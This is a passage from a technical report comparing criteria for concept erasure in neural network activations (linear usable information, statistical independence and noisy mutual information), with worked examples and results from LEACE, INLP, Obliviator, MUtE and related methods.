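| Gemma-2-9B, gender | 53.9% | 63.8% | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-3-12B, gender | 53.9% | 53.9% | 0 | 1.00 |

The upper rows rule out the first Gaussian example as a description of these activations. Sampling error in the class means could not explain them either, since it left only about 0.07 bits in that example. The same rows do not confirm the second Gaussian example, because 0.4 bits or more could still have disappeared. The last row gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true amount.

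INLP removes more directions than LEACE, but it often left the label predictable too. Avitan and colleagues scored INLP at the round that left the label least predictable, subject to a limit on damage to other concepts. Across the 39 combinations of model and label, the probe's accuracy averaged about 14 percentage points above guessing after INLP, compared with about 18.5 after LEACE. Results varied widely. On Mistral-7B, the probe's accuracy for sycophancy was only 0.3 points above guessing after INLP, compared with 37 after LEACE, but for gender it was 29.5 points above guessing, close to the 31.2 after LEACE.

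*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) also notes that nonlinear predictors can still recover the concept after closed-form linear erasure. One version of the paper's method applies LEACE, then a second projection that aims to match the classes' whole distributions, not just their means.

Results on images are similar. He and colleagues applied LEACE to embeddings of celebrity photographs from four vision models, using 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with the attribute above a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance. On the data used to fit the erasure, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5. On new images, linear classifiers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the vision model, and small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

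In the same paper, the AUROC for detecting a chest tube from X-ray embeddings fell from 0.934 to 0.804 after LEACE. The same classifiers may need more data to use the edited embeddings, so the fall does not prove that the edit destroyed information. He and colleagues report neither accuracy nor cross-entropy for these attacks, so their results cannot be converted directly into bits.

### How little a failed probe shows

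In Gemma-3-12B, a probe clearly missed information that was present. After LEACE, Avitan and colleagues' probe predicted gender no better than guessing. They then projected out two more directions from the same activations, and a newly trained probe reached 60.6%. Projecting cannot create information, so the first probe must already have had access to whatever the second one used. They trained each probe for only 200 steps, which may explain why the first one failed.

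The amount of training data probably matters as well. Avitan and colleagues also erased attributes of celebrity photographs from CLIP embeddings and trained each probe on 1,200 images. For 16 of 40 attributes, accuracy after LEACE was within half a point of always guessing the more common class. He and colleagues trained neural networks on embeddings of roughly 23,000 images from the same CLIP model, and on average these networks ranked images well by attribute. Part of the gap may come from measuring ranking instead of accuracy. For a rare attribute such as baldness, a probe can rank images well and still be no more accurate than one that always predicts "not bald".

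Better training would not remove the problem entirely. *LEACE* notes in a footnote that activations could in principle encode a label cryptographically, so that no feasible probe would find it.

The two extra directions that Avitan and colleagues removed also help to locate the surviving information. They chose the directions in which the variances of the two classes differed most after LEACE, so this step targets the kind of signal in the second Gaussian example. In that example, the signal is spread evenly over 767 coordinates, and removing two more would raise the bound on the loss only from about 0.00040 to 0.00041 bits. The effect was much larger in the language models, where average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 56.3% for sycophancy, almost to the level of guessing, and from 73.2% to 62.5% for safety. Accuracy for gender fell less, from 74.3% to 68.7%.

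Much of the label information these probes could use after LEACE therefore lay in one or two directions, especially for sycophancy, although some of the fall may be due to probes that failed to train. For gender, more of the information lay in other directions. Real activations thus seem to fall between the two Gaussian examples, and where they fall depends on the model and the label. LEACE completely removes a difference in means, but how much information survives depends on the differences in variance and shape that it leaves in place.

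## The case for usable information as the erasure criterion

When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss more than doubled, but erasing a random subspace of the same size left the loss unchanged. For activations computed from text, the mutual information I(X;Z) probably stays the same after either edit. People who favour usable information conclude that mutual information is the wrong quantity to track, because it does not distinguish the two edits.

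Usable information measures how well a specified set of classifiers can predict the label. *LEACE* defines the aim of erasure as minimising this quantity and mentions mutual information only as an upper bound on it.

### Predictive families and V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) defined the measure in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They start from a predictive family V, the set of classifiers an observer may use. Each member f maps an activation x to a probability distribution over labels, f[x], and has an output f[∅] for an observer who does not see the activation. The family must satisfy one condition, called optional ignorance. If any member of V ever outputs a distribution P, then V also contains a member that always outputs P. Logistic regression satisfies this because, with all weights at zero, it outputs the same distribution for every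 activation.

The V-entropies are the lowest cross-entropies that members of V can reach or approach, with and without the activation:

H_V(Z|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Z)],

H_V(Z) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Z)].

V-information, or usable information, is the difference:

I_V(X→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|X).

The arrow shows the direction of prediction, which matters because predicting Z from X can be easy for models in V even when predicting X from Z is hard.

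If V contains every possible function, V-information is Shannon's mutual information. The cross-entropy of any classifier equals H(Z|X) plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label distribution at X and the classifier's output. That divergence is zero only when the two agree, and an unrestricted V contains a classifier for which they agree everywhere. When V is restricted, the lowest cross-entropy is H(Z|X) plus the smallest average divergence that V allows. Other choices of V give other familiar measures, such as the variance that a linear regression explains, which is the V-information for a real-valued target and linear predictions with Gaussian errors of fixed size.

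Like Shannon information, V-information is never negative, since an observer can always ignore the activation, and it is zero when X and Z are independent. Under independence, the loss of f at a particular x is the loss of the constant prediction f[x], which V also contains, so the average loss of f over x cannot be lower than that of the best constant. Unlike Shannon information, V-information can also be zero when X and Z are strongly dependent, and the case for usable information depends on this difference.

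*LEACE* describes V-information as a tractable lower bound on I(X;Z). This is correct if V can output the true label frequencies as a constant prediction, because H_V(Z) then equals H(Z), while H_V(Z|X) is at least H(Z|X). Logistic regression meets this condition, but some cruder families do not. For one theorem, Ravfogel and colleagues use classifiers that can only output the probabilities δ and 1−δ. With δ = 0.9 and a balanced binary label that a linear boundary separates perfectly, the usable information is about 1.6 bits, which exceeds the label's entropy of one bit.

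Where the bound holds, I(X;Z) can still take any value up to H(Z) when V-information is zero. Both Gaussian examples with 768 coordinates had zero linear usable information after erasure, but one kept no Shannon information and the other kept almost the whole bit.

### Linear guardedness and equal class means

Ravfogel and colleagues use this measure as a criterion for erasure. A function h ε-guards the activations against Z, with respect to V, if I_V(h(X)→Z) < ε. Linear guardedness in *LEACE* is slightly more general, because it requires that no linear predictor do better than a constant predictor under any convex loss. For cross-entropy, this means the linear usable information is exactly zero.

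This happens if and only if all class means are equal. The proof in *LEACE* is short when restricted to cross-entropy. A linear predictor computes a vector of scores η = b + Wx, one per class, and converts them into probabilities proportional to e^η. Its loss on an activation with label z is

L(η, z) = ln Σᵢ e^(ηᵢ) − η_z,

which is a convex function of η.

Suppose first that every class has the same mean μ. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average, so

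E[L(b + WX, z) | Z = z] ≥ L(b + W E[X | Z = z], z) = L(b + Wμ, z).

The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that outputs the scores b + Wμ for every activation. When the loss is averaged over labels, each linear predictor does no better than some constant predictor. The best constant predictor has loss H(Z), so the linear usable information is zero.

Now suppose that no linear predictor beats a constant. Let pᵢ be the frequency of class i. The predictor with W = 0 and bᵢ = ln pᵢ is then optimal, so the derivative of its expected loss with respect to each row of W must vanish. The derivative of L with respect to ηᵢ is the predicted probability of class i, minus one if the label is i. Hence

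0 = E[(pᵢ − 1[Z = i]) X] = pᵢ (E[X] − E[X | Z = i]).

Since pᵢ is positive, the mean of class i equals the overall mean. If the means differed, this derivative would be nonzero, and a small change in the weights would lower the loss.

A linear score can still rank two classes better than chance when their means are equal. Suppose the edited activations of plural verbs lie at 1, 1, 1 and −3 on some coordinate, and those of singular verbs all lie at 0. Both means are zero, so logistic regression gains nothing from this coordinate. But a random plural verb still scores higher on it than a random singular one 75% of the time. He and colleagues make the general point about AUROC, which measures ranking rather than expected convex loss.

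The condition also concerns the best linear predictor on the whole population. In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from the failure of one trained probe and from full independence.

Belrose and colleagues chose the linear family partly because they doubt that anyone can do much better. Earlier researchers had built erasers against kernel classifiers, which are linear in a fixed set of nonlinear features, and found that an eraser fitted to one kernel protected poorly against others. Belrose and colleagues conjecture in *LEACE* that nobody can protect a concept from general nonlinear adversaries without ruining the activations, unless they know in detail how the data was generated. They also cite evidence that networks encode features in linear subspaces, in which case linear erasure might be enough. But the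 argument that a network cannot use a guarded concept requires V to be expressive enough relative to that network, and linear classifiers do not obviously meet this condition when several nonlinear layers follow the edit.

### Four activations, three families

The amount of usable information left after erasure depends on V. In the example of four activations from the start of the report, the plural verbs lie at 2 and −2 on the second coordinate after erasure, and the singular verbs lie at 1 and −1.

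| Predictive family | Usable information before | Usable information after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Quadratic | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| All functions (Shannon) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Before the edit, the first coordinate separates the classes, and a linear classifier can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero by increasing the weight on that coordinate. After the edit, both class means are zero, so the theorem applies.

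A quadratic classifier can use the score k(y² − 2.5), where y is the second coordinate. The score is 1.5k for plural verbs and −1.5k for singular ones, which gives a cross-entropy of log₂(1 + e^(−1.5k)) bits. This is 0.29 bits at k = 1 and 0.004 bits at k = 4, and it approaches zero as k grows. On this view, the full effect of the erasure was to remove one bit of linearly usable information. It would be false to say that the erasure removed the information about number, because that leaves out the family of classifiers.

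### How transformations change usable information

The data processing inequality does not hold for V-information, which Xu and colleagues explain with RSA encryption. An observer with the public key and unlimited computation could work out either the plain text or the encrypted text from the other, so both have the same Shannon information about any label, such as a document's topic. But if V is a class of language-processing models, the encrypted text has almost no usable information about the topic, and decrypting it creates usable information.

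For Shannon information, an observer of X can always compute t(X) and then apply the best classifier for t(X). With a restricted V, that combined function may lie outside V. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) remark in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that Xu and colleagues did not explicitly prove that the inequality can fail. The erased points above prove that it can, because squaring the second coordinate sends the plural verbs to 4 and the singular ones to 1, which raises the linear usable information from zero to one bit.

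Invertible affine maps have no such effect. If A is an invertible matrix, a probe with weights W on X makes the same predictions as a probe with weights WA⁻¹ and an adjusted constant on AX + c. The best cross-entropy is therefore the same for X and AX + c, provided V doesn't limit or penalize the size of the weights.

An erasure procedure can depend on the choice of coordinates even when its criterion does not. Jin and colleagues take two independent standard Gaussian variables, S and N, and use the sign of S as the label. The activations are (S + aN, N), so changing a only shears the plane and never changes the linear usable information. Each round of iterative nullspace projection removes the direction of a probe's weights, which is (1, −a) in the first round. When a = 0, this leaves only N, and the procedure stops. For any other a, it leaves a multiple of aS + (1 + a²)N, which still predicts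 the label, so a second round removes the remaining dimension. In their simulations with large samples, the procedure took one round in all 20 runs without a shear, and at least two in all 20 runs for each of five shears.

The difference of the class means avoids this problem here because it points along (1, 0) for every a, so mean projection and LEACE both leave activations that depend only on N. The number of rounds iterative projection takes is therefore a poor measure of how many dimensions a concept occupies.

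Nonlinear invertible maps can change linear usable information completely. Consider the map

(u, y) → (u + y², y),

which subtracting y² from the first coordinate undoes. It moves the erased plural verbs from (0, ±2) to (4, ±2) and the singular ones from (0, ±1) to (1, ±1), so a threshold on the first coordinate now separates them. The linear usable information has gone from zero to one bit, and the inverse map takes it back to zero. The Shannon information is one bit throughout.

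### Two experiments with constant Shannon information

Researchers have seen the same effect in trained networks. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) used invertible encoders made of 30 layers similar to the map above, with small neural networks computing how far to shift the coordinates. They split images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves, encoded each half, and trained the encoders to increase an estimate of the mutual information between the two codes. Because the encoders were invertible, training could not change the true mutual information between the codes or the information each code contains about the digit.

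A linear classifier on the raw pixels of the top half recognised the digit about 85% of the time. During training, a linear classifier on the encoded top half surpassed that accuracy, and the estimated information also rose. The estimators were usefully biased towards codes that a simple classifier could use.

Tschannen and colleagues then trained an encoder of the same kind against a linear classifier, to make digits as hard as possible for it to recognise. The encoder started close to the identity map, so linear accuracy on its code was initially roughly the same as on raw pixels. A separate linear classifier trained on the finished code did significantly worse. This experiment is the closer parallel to erasure because it lowered linear accuracy without removing any Shannon information. However, the encoder kept all its dimensions and was invertible by construction, whereas a projection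 is invertible only on the activations that occur. Tschannen and colleagues also give a thought experiment using PNG compression, which is invertible. Compressing both halves of an image preserves all the mutual information between them, but a linear classifier would probably do worse on the compressed bits than on pixels.

Xu and colleagues ran their experiment on 20-frame video clips of two moving digits. They measured usable information between frames using PixelCNN++, a neural network that predicts images, as the predictive family. In a version with random motion, usable information between two frames fell as the time between them grew. An algorithm that joins the frames into a tree with the greatest total usable information then recovered the order of the whole clip.

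In the other version, the digits moved by deterministic rules, so every pair of frames had the same Shannon mutual information. An algorithm based on mutual information could not have ordered them. The algorithm based on usable information, with PixelCNN++ as the family, still ordered frames fewer than nine steps apart. Its estimates were less regular than for random motion, which Xu and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

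### Estimating usable information from a sample

Defenders of V-information also point out that they can estimate it with a guarantee. The estimate uses the same formula on a sample of N labelled activations. Suppose that every log-probability that V can assign lies between −B and B. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate differs from the true V-information by at most

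4R_N + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N).

R_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the log-probabilities in V can match random signs on N examples. For many families it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

The family has to be limited because of the first term. The set of all functions can fit any labels on a sample of distinct activations, so the estimate it gives equals the label's full entropy, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. Linear probes have the same problem in small samples, since in 768 dimensions a linear boundary can separate any labelling of 769 points in general position.

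The theorem is useful for erasure because it gives an upper bound on V-information. If the best linear probe gains almost nothing on a large enough sample, the true linear usable information must be small. The bound can still be quite high in practice. If V never assigns a label a probability below 0.01, the bound's second term alone is about 0.36 bits for 10,000 examples at 95% confidence, and about 0.036 bits for a million.

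### The reply to the invariance argument about probing

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) accepts the mathematics behind Pimentel and colleagues' claim that a perfect probe would reveal nothing about BERT, but concludes that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". The paper compares BERT with a function that assigns each sentence its own integer. Both preserve all the Shannon information in the sentence, but BERT's output is far more useful because BERT has done computation that makes properties of the sentence easier to predict. Mutual information doesn't reflect this difference because it places no limit on the observer's computation.

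Hewitt and colleagues extend V-information to measure what a representation adds to a baseline B. They train one probe on B together with the representation, and another on B with zeros in place of the representation. The difference between the two probes' cross-entropies estimates the conditional usable information I_V(X→Z|B).

They tested this on ELMo, an older language network with a context-free input layer and two contextual layers, using linear probes for part of speech. When they probed each layer alone and subtracted the input layer's result, the first contextual layer gained 0.20 bits and the second 0.16, so information seemed to fade with depth. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits. Much of the apparent decline came from tags that the word alone determines, which became harder for the probe to read in the second layer. In RoBERTa, a transformer related to BERT, part-of-speech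 information that was not available in the input layer also stayed accessible into deeper layers. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the trend.

The conditional measure gives a linear version of the earlier formula for the loss. Since X = PX + (bᵀX)a, a linear classifier on the pair (PX, bᵀX) can do exactly what a linear classifier on X can do. Therefore, for linear V,

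I_V(X→Z) − I_V(PX→Z) = I_V(bᵀX→Z | PX).

The right-hand side is the usable information that the removed coordinate adds for a linear probe that already has the rest. On the four points it is one bit, while the Shannon version, I(bᵀX;Z|PX), is zero. A linear probe cannot use the redundancy between the two coordinates, so erasure removes all the information about Z that the probe could use.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use the same conditional quantity to compare representations. They call two representations functionally similar for a task, under V, if neither adds usable information about the task to the other. By this definition, the original four points and their erased version are similar for an observer who can use every function, but different for a linear observer, for whom the original adds one bit to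 the erased version.

### Limits on data and computing time

V-information assumes that the observer finds the best classifier in V, however much data or time the search takes. Two later measures drop this assumption.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, limit the observer's data and prior knowledge. Pimentel was also the first author of the invariance argument, and this later paper calls its conclusion unintuitive. The observer is a Bayesian agent with a family of models and a prior over them. After N labelled examples d_N, the agent predicts with its updated beliefs. Bayesian mutual information is

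I_θ(X→Z | d_N) = H_θ(Z | d_N) − H_θ(Z | X, d_N),

where each term is the agent's average log loss under the true distribution.

Bayesian mutual information can be negative, because a badly informed agent may predict worse after seeing the extra variable. For example, suppose an agent starts out believing that two independent fair coins match two times out of three. Its cross-entropy for one coin is one bit before it sees the other and about 1.085 bits afterward, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits. As with V-information, processing can raise the measure. With unlimited data, it converges to V-information under standard regularity conditions. Pimentel and Cotterell tested it on part-of-speech tags and grammatical relations. With very little training data, BERT's activations made less information available to the agent than a simple categorical distribution did, because the agent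 overfitted.

Finzi and colleagues limit computing time. They object that V-entropy restricts only the time a model needs to make a prediction, and not the time needed to find the model, so its minimum may belong to a classifier that nobody could train. Their definition considers every program P that models a dataset D within a time limit T, and picks the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(D)],

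the length of the program plus the bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of the data, the structure that an observer with that much time can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which is the part that still looks random. For example, a pseudorandom generator that stretches a seed of k random bits into n bits has an output with a Shannon entropy of only k. An observer restricted to polynomial time finds almost n bits of randomness in it and almost no structure.

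Nobody appears to have applied either measure to concept erasure. Finzi and colleagues use epiplexity to compare training data, *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies it to financial markets, and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) applies it to the energy cost of learning. Learning curves based on Bayesian mutual information could help show whether LEACE destroyed the information about chest tubes in He and colleagues' X-ray embeddings or only increased the number of examples needed to learn it.

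The version of epiplexity for labels given activations would treat a quadratic probe very differently from the search that recovers a text from its activations. A quadratic rule for the four points is a short program, but the program for the search must include the network itself. A model with eight billion weights, stored at four bits each, adds 32 billion bits. Predicting a two-valued label shortens the description by at most one bit, so with fewer than about 32 billion labelled texts, the shortest description would leave the search out. Finzi and colleagues also allow the observer to start with a given string, such as the model's weights. If an attacker already has the network, those 32 billion bits no longer count towards the program's length, and only the time limit could rule the search out.

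## The case for statistical independence as the erasure criterion

A guarantee stated in usable information holds only for the classifiers in V. The four erased points had no linearly usable information, but squaring one coordinate let a linear classifier recover the whole bit. People who want erasure to hold against every observer therefore consider the unchanged mutual information accurate, because the label is still in the activations in a form that linear classifiers cannot use. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, describe the goal of erasure as protection against all adversaries. Simai and colleagues add that, without a proof, nobody knows whether a nonlinear method has removed an attribute or only made it harder to recover.

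### What zero mutual information guarantees

Let Y = f(X) be the edited activation. Its mutual information with the label is

I(Y;Z) = Σ p(z) D(P(Y|Z=z) ‖ P(Y)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of Y within one class and its overall distribution. D is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal. So I(Y;Z) is zero exactly when Y has the same distribution for every label. LEACE makes only the means of these distributions equal.

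If the distributions are identical, Y and Z are independent, so usable information is zero for every predictive family. Later processing cannot restore this information, because applying the same function g to identical distributions produces identical distributions, and this holds for any g, including the rest of the network.

The guarantee weakens gradually when independence is only approximate. If a two-valued label is balanced and I(Y;Z) is 0.01 bits, Fano's inequality implies that no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can be right more than about 56% of the time. Zero linearly usable information puts no such limit on nonlinear classifiers.

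### Merging inputs or adding randomness

An injective eraser, however nonlinear, removes no Shannon information about the label. So if each text has one label and its own activation, I(Y;Z) stays at its maximum, H(Z).

A deterministic eraser can achieve independence only by merging activations from different classes. The proportion of plural cases at each output must match the proportion in the whole population. In the four-point example, an eraser could send (1, 2) and (−1, 1) to one output, and (1, −2) and (−1, −1) to another. Half of the cases at each output are then plural, as in the whole population.

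For some probability distributions, a deterministic eraser can achieve independence only by mapping every text to the same output. Suppose two plural texts each make up 50% of the plural cases, and two singular texts make up 60% and 40% of the singular cases. Independence requires each output to receive equal shares of both classes, which here is possible only if one output receives all four texts.

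A random eraser can do better. It sends one plural text to output 1 and the other to output 2. It sends the rarer singular text to output 2. It sends the more common singular text to output 1 with probability 5/6 and to output 2 with probability 1/6. Each output then has probability 1/2 in both classes.

The randomness has to be tailored to the class distributions. Adding independent Gaussian noise with the same distribution to every activation lowers I(Y;Z) but never makes it zero, because class distributions that differ before the noise is added still differ afterward.

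### How much information can survive perfect erasure

A constant output is independent of everything, so independence alone is not a sufficient goal. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* treats erasure as a constrained optimisation. With Y for the edited activation and Z for the label, the problem is to choose f to

maximise I(Y;X) subject to I(Y;Z) ≤ ε.

The first quantity measures how much information the output retains about the original activation, and the second measures leakage. Perfect erasure means ε = 0. The eraser takes only the activation as input, so it also works on texts without a recorded label.

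The paper assumes that there are finitely many possible activations and outputs, that there are more activations than labels, and that no activation occurs in two classes. It justifies the finite set with the example of English word embeddings, since English has finitely many words.

Because X determines Z under these assumptions, the chain rule gives

I(Y;X) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X|Z).

Perfect erasure makes the first term zero, and the second is at most H(X|Z), which here equals H(X) − H(Z). Perfect erasure therefore removes at least as much information as the entropy of the label, which is one bit for a balanced binary label.

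A deterministic eraser reaches this bound only if it is one-to-one within each class, so that the output and the label together identify the original activation. To erase the concept, it must also give every class the same output distribution. Both conditions can hold only if every class has the same number of activations, with the same probabilities in any order. The slides for *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* show three classes, each with four activations whose probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in a different order. The eraser maps the three activations with probability 0.4 to one output, the three with probability 0.3 to another, and so on. The output reveals nothing about the class and retains H(X|Z), about 1.85 bits, of information about the activation.

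This matching condition determines whether a deterministic eraser can reach the bound. The slides list it as necessary and sufficient for perfect erasure, but it isn't necessary, because a constant function erases perfectly whatever the classes look like.

For classes that do not match, the paper uses a random eraser that gives every class the same output distribution Q, taken either from one of the classes or from a numerical search. The goal for each class is a coupling (a joint distribution of activations and outputs with the required marginals) with the lowest possible entropy. Finding one is NP-hard, so the paper uses a greedy approximation. In the example of the 50/50 and 60/40 classes, the random eraser with two outputs is a lowest-entropy coupling and retains about 0.80 bits, compared with the bound of 0.99 bits.

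*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* states that the bound cannot be achieved when the classes are unequal, but its argument covers only deterministic erasers. A random eraser with a third output achieves the bound. The table shows how to divide each text's share of its class among the outputs.

| Text | Share of its class | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plural A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
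| plural B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| singular A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| singular B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The outputs have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in both classes, so they carry no information about number. Given the label, each output identifies the text, so the full 0.99 bits remain. A similar eraser exists for any finite classes. Its output lists the real text and a randomly drawn decoy from every other class, without marking which is real. Perfect erasure therefore never has to remove more than H(Z) of Shannon information.

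The paper tested its erasers on synthetic three-dimensional points, with 10,000 samples from each of two classes. LEACE and iterative nullspace projection retained much of the information about the original points but leaked the class. FaRM and KRaM, two earlier nonlinear methods, hid the class but lost much of the other information. The paper's own erasers leaked nothing measurable, and they reached the bound when the class distributions matched. The paper estimated these quantities with trained classifiers, so they measure usable information.

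On GloVe word vectors and GPT-4 text embeddings, the paper's method leaked less than the others and retained about as much as the nonlinear ones. For these data, the method first had to estimate each class's distribution from samples. The paper notes that this is difficult when samples are few, and the GPT-4 embeddings have 3,072 dimensions.

### Training nonlinear erasers towards independence

Other methods train an eraser to make the class distributions match. Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures the covariance between nonlinear features of Y and of Z. For a two-valued label, HSIC is proportional to the squared distance between the class means in the feature space. The four erased points, for example, have equal ordinary class means, but the mean of the squared second coordinate differs between the classes.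 With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, HSIC detects all such differences, and its true value is zero only when Y and Z are independent.

Obliviator repeats two steps. First, an encoder network learns to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept, while keeping the HSIC high between its output and the original activation and, if available, a task label. Solving an eigenvalue problem then selects features of the output that align with the information to keep and have no covariance with the concept. These features are the input to the next round. On activations from BERT fine-tuned for the task, the best earlier methods left nonlinear probes 12 to 14 percentage points above chance on three datasets, while Obliviator brought them close to chance.

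Simai and colleagues train an encoder and a decoder that receives Y and the label Z and tries to reconstruct X. Their loss is the squared reconstruction error plus an HSIC penalty on Y and Z. They prove that if reconstruction is exact and Y is independent of Z, then Y retains H(X|Z) bits about X, the most that any Y independent of Z can retain. The theorem does not establish that training reaches this point. They also assume that X is an injective function of the label and a hidden variable independent of the label. This makes each class's distribution a relabelled copy of the hidden variable's distribution, which is the matching condition in another form.

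*MUtE* maps each class onto the same standard Gaussian, using a different invertible map for each class. It alternates between a rotation shared by all classes and a class-specific adjustment that makes each coordinate normally distributed. Two different activations from the same class never map to the same output, but activations from different classes do. Since new activations come without labels, a classifier predicts the class to determine which map to apply. Misclassified activations go through the wrong map, and *MUtE* shows that these errors prevent exact convergence.

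Avitan and colleagues designed MANCE to run after another eraser. It trains a nonlinear probe and moves each activation in small steps that weaken the signal the probe uses. The steps follow only directions in which neighbouring unedited activations vary. MANCE retrains the probe every eight rounds because a new probe may find a signal that the old one missed. The method targets trained probes and does not measure independence directly. When applied after LEACE, MANCE lowered the average gap between probe accuracy and the accuracy of always guessing the most common class from 19.1 to 1.5 percentage points. These averages cover the 38 of 39 combinations of model and label in which accuracy on a control task fell by at most one point.

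### The loss of other information

Critics object that such erasers damage too much else. Saillenfest and Lemberger warned that nonlinear erasure functions may harm information unrelated to the concept, and learned a projection instead. The losses can be far larger than expected from removing one bit. When *MUtE* erased gender from BERT activations of biographies, the accuracy of a profession classifier fell from 80.0% to 70.2%, compared with 55.4% after erasure with FaRM and 51.2% with KRaM. On GPT-2 activations, Akbari and colleagues found that FaRM and KRaM reduced profession accuracy almost to chance.

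Much of this damage seems to come from the erasure methods. On BERT activations, Simai and colleagues' eraser kept profession accuracy at about 74% with a gender probe at about 56%, which they describe as roughly chance. At the same gender leakage, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 56%, or 61% when it could use profession labels during erasure.

The trade-off also depends on the network. On activations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, Obliviator, when given profession labels, erased gender with only a mild loss of profession accuracy. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a fixed link between gender and profession in the world. But better training can't prevent all of the loss, because independence also removes whatever a correlated feature reveals about the label.

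### Dependence that training does not detect

An eraser fitted to a sample can remove only the dependence that its training objective detects. Akbari and colleagues restrict HSIC to smooth functions because a sufficiently complicated function could appear to reveal a dependence in a finite sample even when the variables are independent. They therefore assume that any real dependence is smooth.

For text, the argument depends heavily on this assumption. Training doesn't force these networks to make any two activations exactly equal. If all outputs stay distinct, I(Y;Z) over the discrete population of texts is still H(Z), even when every held-out probe is at chance. *MUtE* avoids this problem in its theory by replacing each text's single point with a narrow probability distribution. In practice, researchers check these erasers with trained probes and smooth statistics, so they demonstrate low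 usable information for a broad family of classifiers.

Defenders of independence can reply that aiming for it still improves the eraser. A linear eraser has nothing left to remove once the class means are equal, whereas HSIC still penalises differences in spread and shape. Akbari and colleagues tested the result with several kinds of nonlinear probe and reported the most accurate one.

The sample also has to represent the population. Akbari and colleagues resampled tweets so that 80% of the happy ones were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English. The more they skewed the sample, the more erasure reduced sentiment accuracy, which they attribute to biased estimates of HSIC.

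Avitan and colleagues found more leakage after erasure with Obliviator than its developers, Akbari and colleagues, had. When Avitan and colleagues limited the loss on a control task to one percentage point, probes remained 4.3 points above chance on average and reached chance in 13 of 39 settings. For gender, probes stayed above chance on all 13 models, even with a five-point limit. The two sets of results are compatible, because Akbari and colleagues set no such limit and kept erasing until their probes were near chance.

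MANCE combined with LEACE and a further projection reached chance in 34 of the 38 settings where it met the five-point limit. Avitan and colleagues caution that such measurements don't guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable.

### Mutual information as a measure of what survives

When used to measure what an eraser preserves, I(Y;X) ignores how accessible the information is. Defenders of usable information make the same objection to I(X;Z). The eraser that hides each real text among decoys reaches the theoretical maximum, yet a classifier may get little use from its output.

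The choice of which activations to merge matters even for an observer with unlimited computation. In the four-point example, suppose a positive second coordinate means past tense and a negative one means present tense. Merging (1, 2) with (−1, 1), and (1, −2) with (−1, −1), preserves the tense exactly. Merging (1, 2) with (−1, −1), and (1, −2) with (−1, 1), combines one past and one present verb in each output, so nothing about tense remains. Both erasers make the output independent of number and keep one bit about the activation, which is the maximum I(Y;X).

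Reconstruction does not determine which output to choose, because the decoder of Simai and colleagues also receives the label and could reconstruct the activation perfectly from either one. They exclude such alternative pairings by assuming that the hidden variable's distribution has no symmetries, for instance because all its values have different probabilities. The four equally likely points violate this assumption.

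*MUtE* acknowledges that its goal permits "arbitrary topological distortions" and addresses them with a geometric preference. Its first step moves each class's median to the origin, so it tends to merge activations that differ by roughly the same shift. After it erased gender from GloVe vectors, the correlation between word similarities and human judgments was 0.71, compared with 0.70 before. The correlation fell to 0.53 with FaRM and 0.33 with KRaM. Local structure suffered more. Only 19% of each word's closest neighbours stayed the same, though this was still more than with FaRM (13%) or KRaM (10%).

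Obliviator's output may have fewer dimensions than the original activation. Avitan and colleagues point out that a probe can still read such a vector, but the vector cannot go directly back into the network.

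## The case for measuring with noise or under a changed distribution

Full independence is hard to reach partly because Shannon's formula counts every difference between two activations, however small. The third response keeps the formula but changes the variables that go into it. One version adds noise so that tiny differences no longer matter. The other calculates mutual information under a distribution in which the removed and remaining parts of the activation are independent.

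### The information-bottleneck debate

The argument for noise comes from a dispute about how networks learn. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that the mutual information between a layer and the network's input rises briefly during training and then falls for a long time. They interpreted the decline as the network discarding details irrelevant to its task, and argued that this helps it perform well on new data.

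*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) reviews the objection that the true mutual information in this network could not have changed. Each layer is a deterministic function of the input, and the network's activation function, tanh, is strictly increasing, so for almost all weights, different inputs have different activations. The experiment used 4,096 equally likely inputs, so the mutual information between the input and any such layer is log₂ 4096, or 12 bits, throughout training. The mutual information between such a layer and the label is also constant.

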